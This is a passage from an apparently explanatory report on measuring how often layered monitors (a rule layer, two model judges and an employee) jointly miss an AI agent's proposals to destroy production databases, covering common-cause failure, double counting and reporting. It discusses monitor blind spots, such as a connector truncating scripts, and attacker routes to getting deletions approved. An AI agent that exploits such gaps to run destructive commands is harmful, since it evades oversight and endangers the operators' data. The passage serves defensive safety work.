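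The account permission described earlier, which stops the agent from deleting any database, could lower the joint miss rate more than all three changes. With the same 5% chance of an oversight, that rate would be at most 0.03% on average.

None of the three purchases fixes a fault that bypasses the layers. Suppose that in 0.2% of dangerous proposals, the connector cuts off the script before the delete command. The rule layer and both judges never receive the command, and the employee reads a summary that omits it, so at least 0.2% of dangerous proposals get through. The company then can't meet a 0.1% target by improving the layers. Eslamimehr (2026) proves in *SAGE*, a proposed design for controlling high-risk AI systems, that when a cause that defeats every layer is more common than the target allows, the target can be met only by making that cause less common.

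### Mistakes that change the result

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 risk studies of British fuel storage tanks. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, asked for the review after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Many of the errors it found would be easy to repeat with language models.

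One mistake is to count the same component as both a cause of failure and a protection against it. One fuel company listed a failure of its automatic tank gauge among the events that could start an overfill, then took credit for the gauge's alarm as a layer that would stop one. A broken gauge would have caused the overfill and disabled the alarm. A company gives a same-model judge the same undeserved credit if it applies the judge's general miss rate to errors that the model itself made.

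Double counting can also make the risk look too high. The common-shock formula uses q, the miss rate when the shared cause is absent. If the company uses p instead, it counts the shared misses in both terms, and the judges' joint miss rate becomes 0.046 + 0.954 × 0.10², or 5.6%, instead of 4.9%. A joint miss rate measured in a test needs no β, because it already includes the shared misses. If the company measured 4.9% and then added 4.6% for the shared cause, the error would be larger. The total of 9.5% would mean that the second judge catches almost nothing that the first misses, when in the test it caught about half.

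Miss rates measured on easy cases have the opposite effect and make the result too low. If we assume that the employee catches nothing, the rule layer's 6% miss rate on the collections its developers used to improve it gives the stack a joint miss rate of 0.3%, while its 53% miss rate on the remaining collection gives 2.6%. A large difference between miss rates on old and new test cases is the clearest sign of this problem. Chambers and colleagues found a related habit among the fuel companies, which usually copied a failure probability of 0.1 for tank gauges and for operators' responses to alarms from a standard, without evidence from the site.

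A test with no joint misses doesn't confirm independence. If the true joint miss rate were 0.13%, a test of 560 dangerous commands would show no joint misses about half the time. By the 3/N rule, the company would need about 11,500 dangerous commands with no joint misses to support the independence estimate of 0.026%. No employee could review that many with normal attention, so the company will have to build its estimate from smaller groups of layers, and the result will depend on how it combines them.

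Some formulas give better safety scores as the layers become more alike. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the safety of an agent with three layers. The bound rises from 0.785 to 0.860 as the rate at which two layers fail together rises from 0.5% to 3%, but the paper warns that the true risk also rises. When failures overlap more, it is less common for at least one layer to fail but more common for all of them to fail together. A company whose safety score rises after it replaces a distinct judge with a copy of another layer should check whether the score measures how often any layer fails or how often they all do.

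Finally, a single figure can hide how little the company knows. If β may be between 0.34 and 0.58 and the rule layer's miss rate between 6% and 53%, the 0.64% in the third row becomes a range of 0.2% to 3.2%. The low end combines the best values of both inputs and the high end combines the worst, so the range is not a 95% interval, but it shows that the second decimal place in 0.64% is meaningless. Only one of the 15 fuel-tank studies included a sensitivity analysis, and it varied just one input.

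### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and see which parts rest on evidence. For the database, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent proposes a command that would destroy production data, and the command runs |
| Common-cause groups | Both judges and the employee (catalogue entry); the same-model judge and the employee (base model); the rule layer and both judges (connector, specification); both judges (prompt, cloud account) |
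| Joint counts | None yet for these two judges |
| Source of β | 0.46, from a published test of two Claude judges on other commands |
| Joint miss rate | 0.64%, with a range of 0.2% to 3.2% and no credit for the employee |
| Deferrals | Misses, because the employee sees every command that the other layers do not block |
| Model versions | The model name returned with each verdict, and the date |
| False alarms | Share of harmless commands that the stack blocks, from the same test |
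| Attackers | Not covered by the joint miss rate; see separate statement |

After the company runs a joint test, it should replace the third entry with the four counts for each pair of layers, so that readers can calculate p, J, φ and β. Eslamimehr also wants measured miss correlations in the file of evidence that a company signs before releasing a system.

If β comes from elsewhere, the report should explain why it might apply. The IAEA sets this as the minimum for a nuclear plant that has to use generic values, and warns that such values give no insight into how the plant could improve. The company would have to admit that its judges come from two developers, while the published pair came from one, and that nobody had adapted the test commands to its databases.

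How deferrals are counted matters even for judges that rarely defer. In Yang's test, counting deferrals as misses raises the joint misses of Haiku and Opus from 29 to 35. The report should give both figures if it is unclear who handles a deferred command.

The entry for model versions should give the name the provider returned, not the one in the company's settings file. Yang requested a DeepSeek model under the general name "deepseek-chat", and the provider answered all 1,638 requests with a model called "deepseek-v4-flash".

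Ghanem and Al-Bander would add a statement of scope to every record that supports a conclusion. It covers whether the system read the whole item, which population the item came from, and what the analyst left out and why. A secure log can't replace this statement, because the log may accurately preserve a verdict based on only half a script. They also describe web pages whose content had changed between two checks. In 294 of 298 cases, the page was exactly the same length, so checking length alone would have missed nearly every change.

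The statement about attackers needs its own tests. It should list the attacks the company tried on the assembled stack, how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attacker could learn from refusals, and how often the command ran. It should also list the smallest sets of records and components an attacker would have to corrupt to get a deletion approved, and confirm that the company can restore the database from a backup the agent cannot reach.
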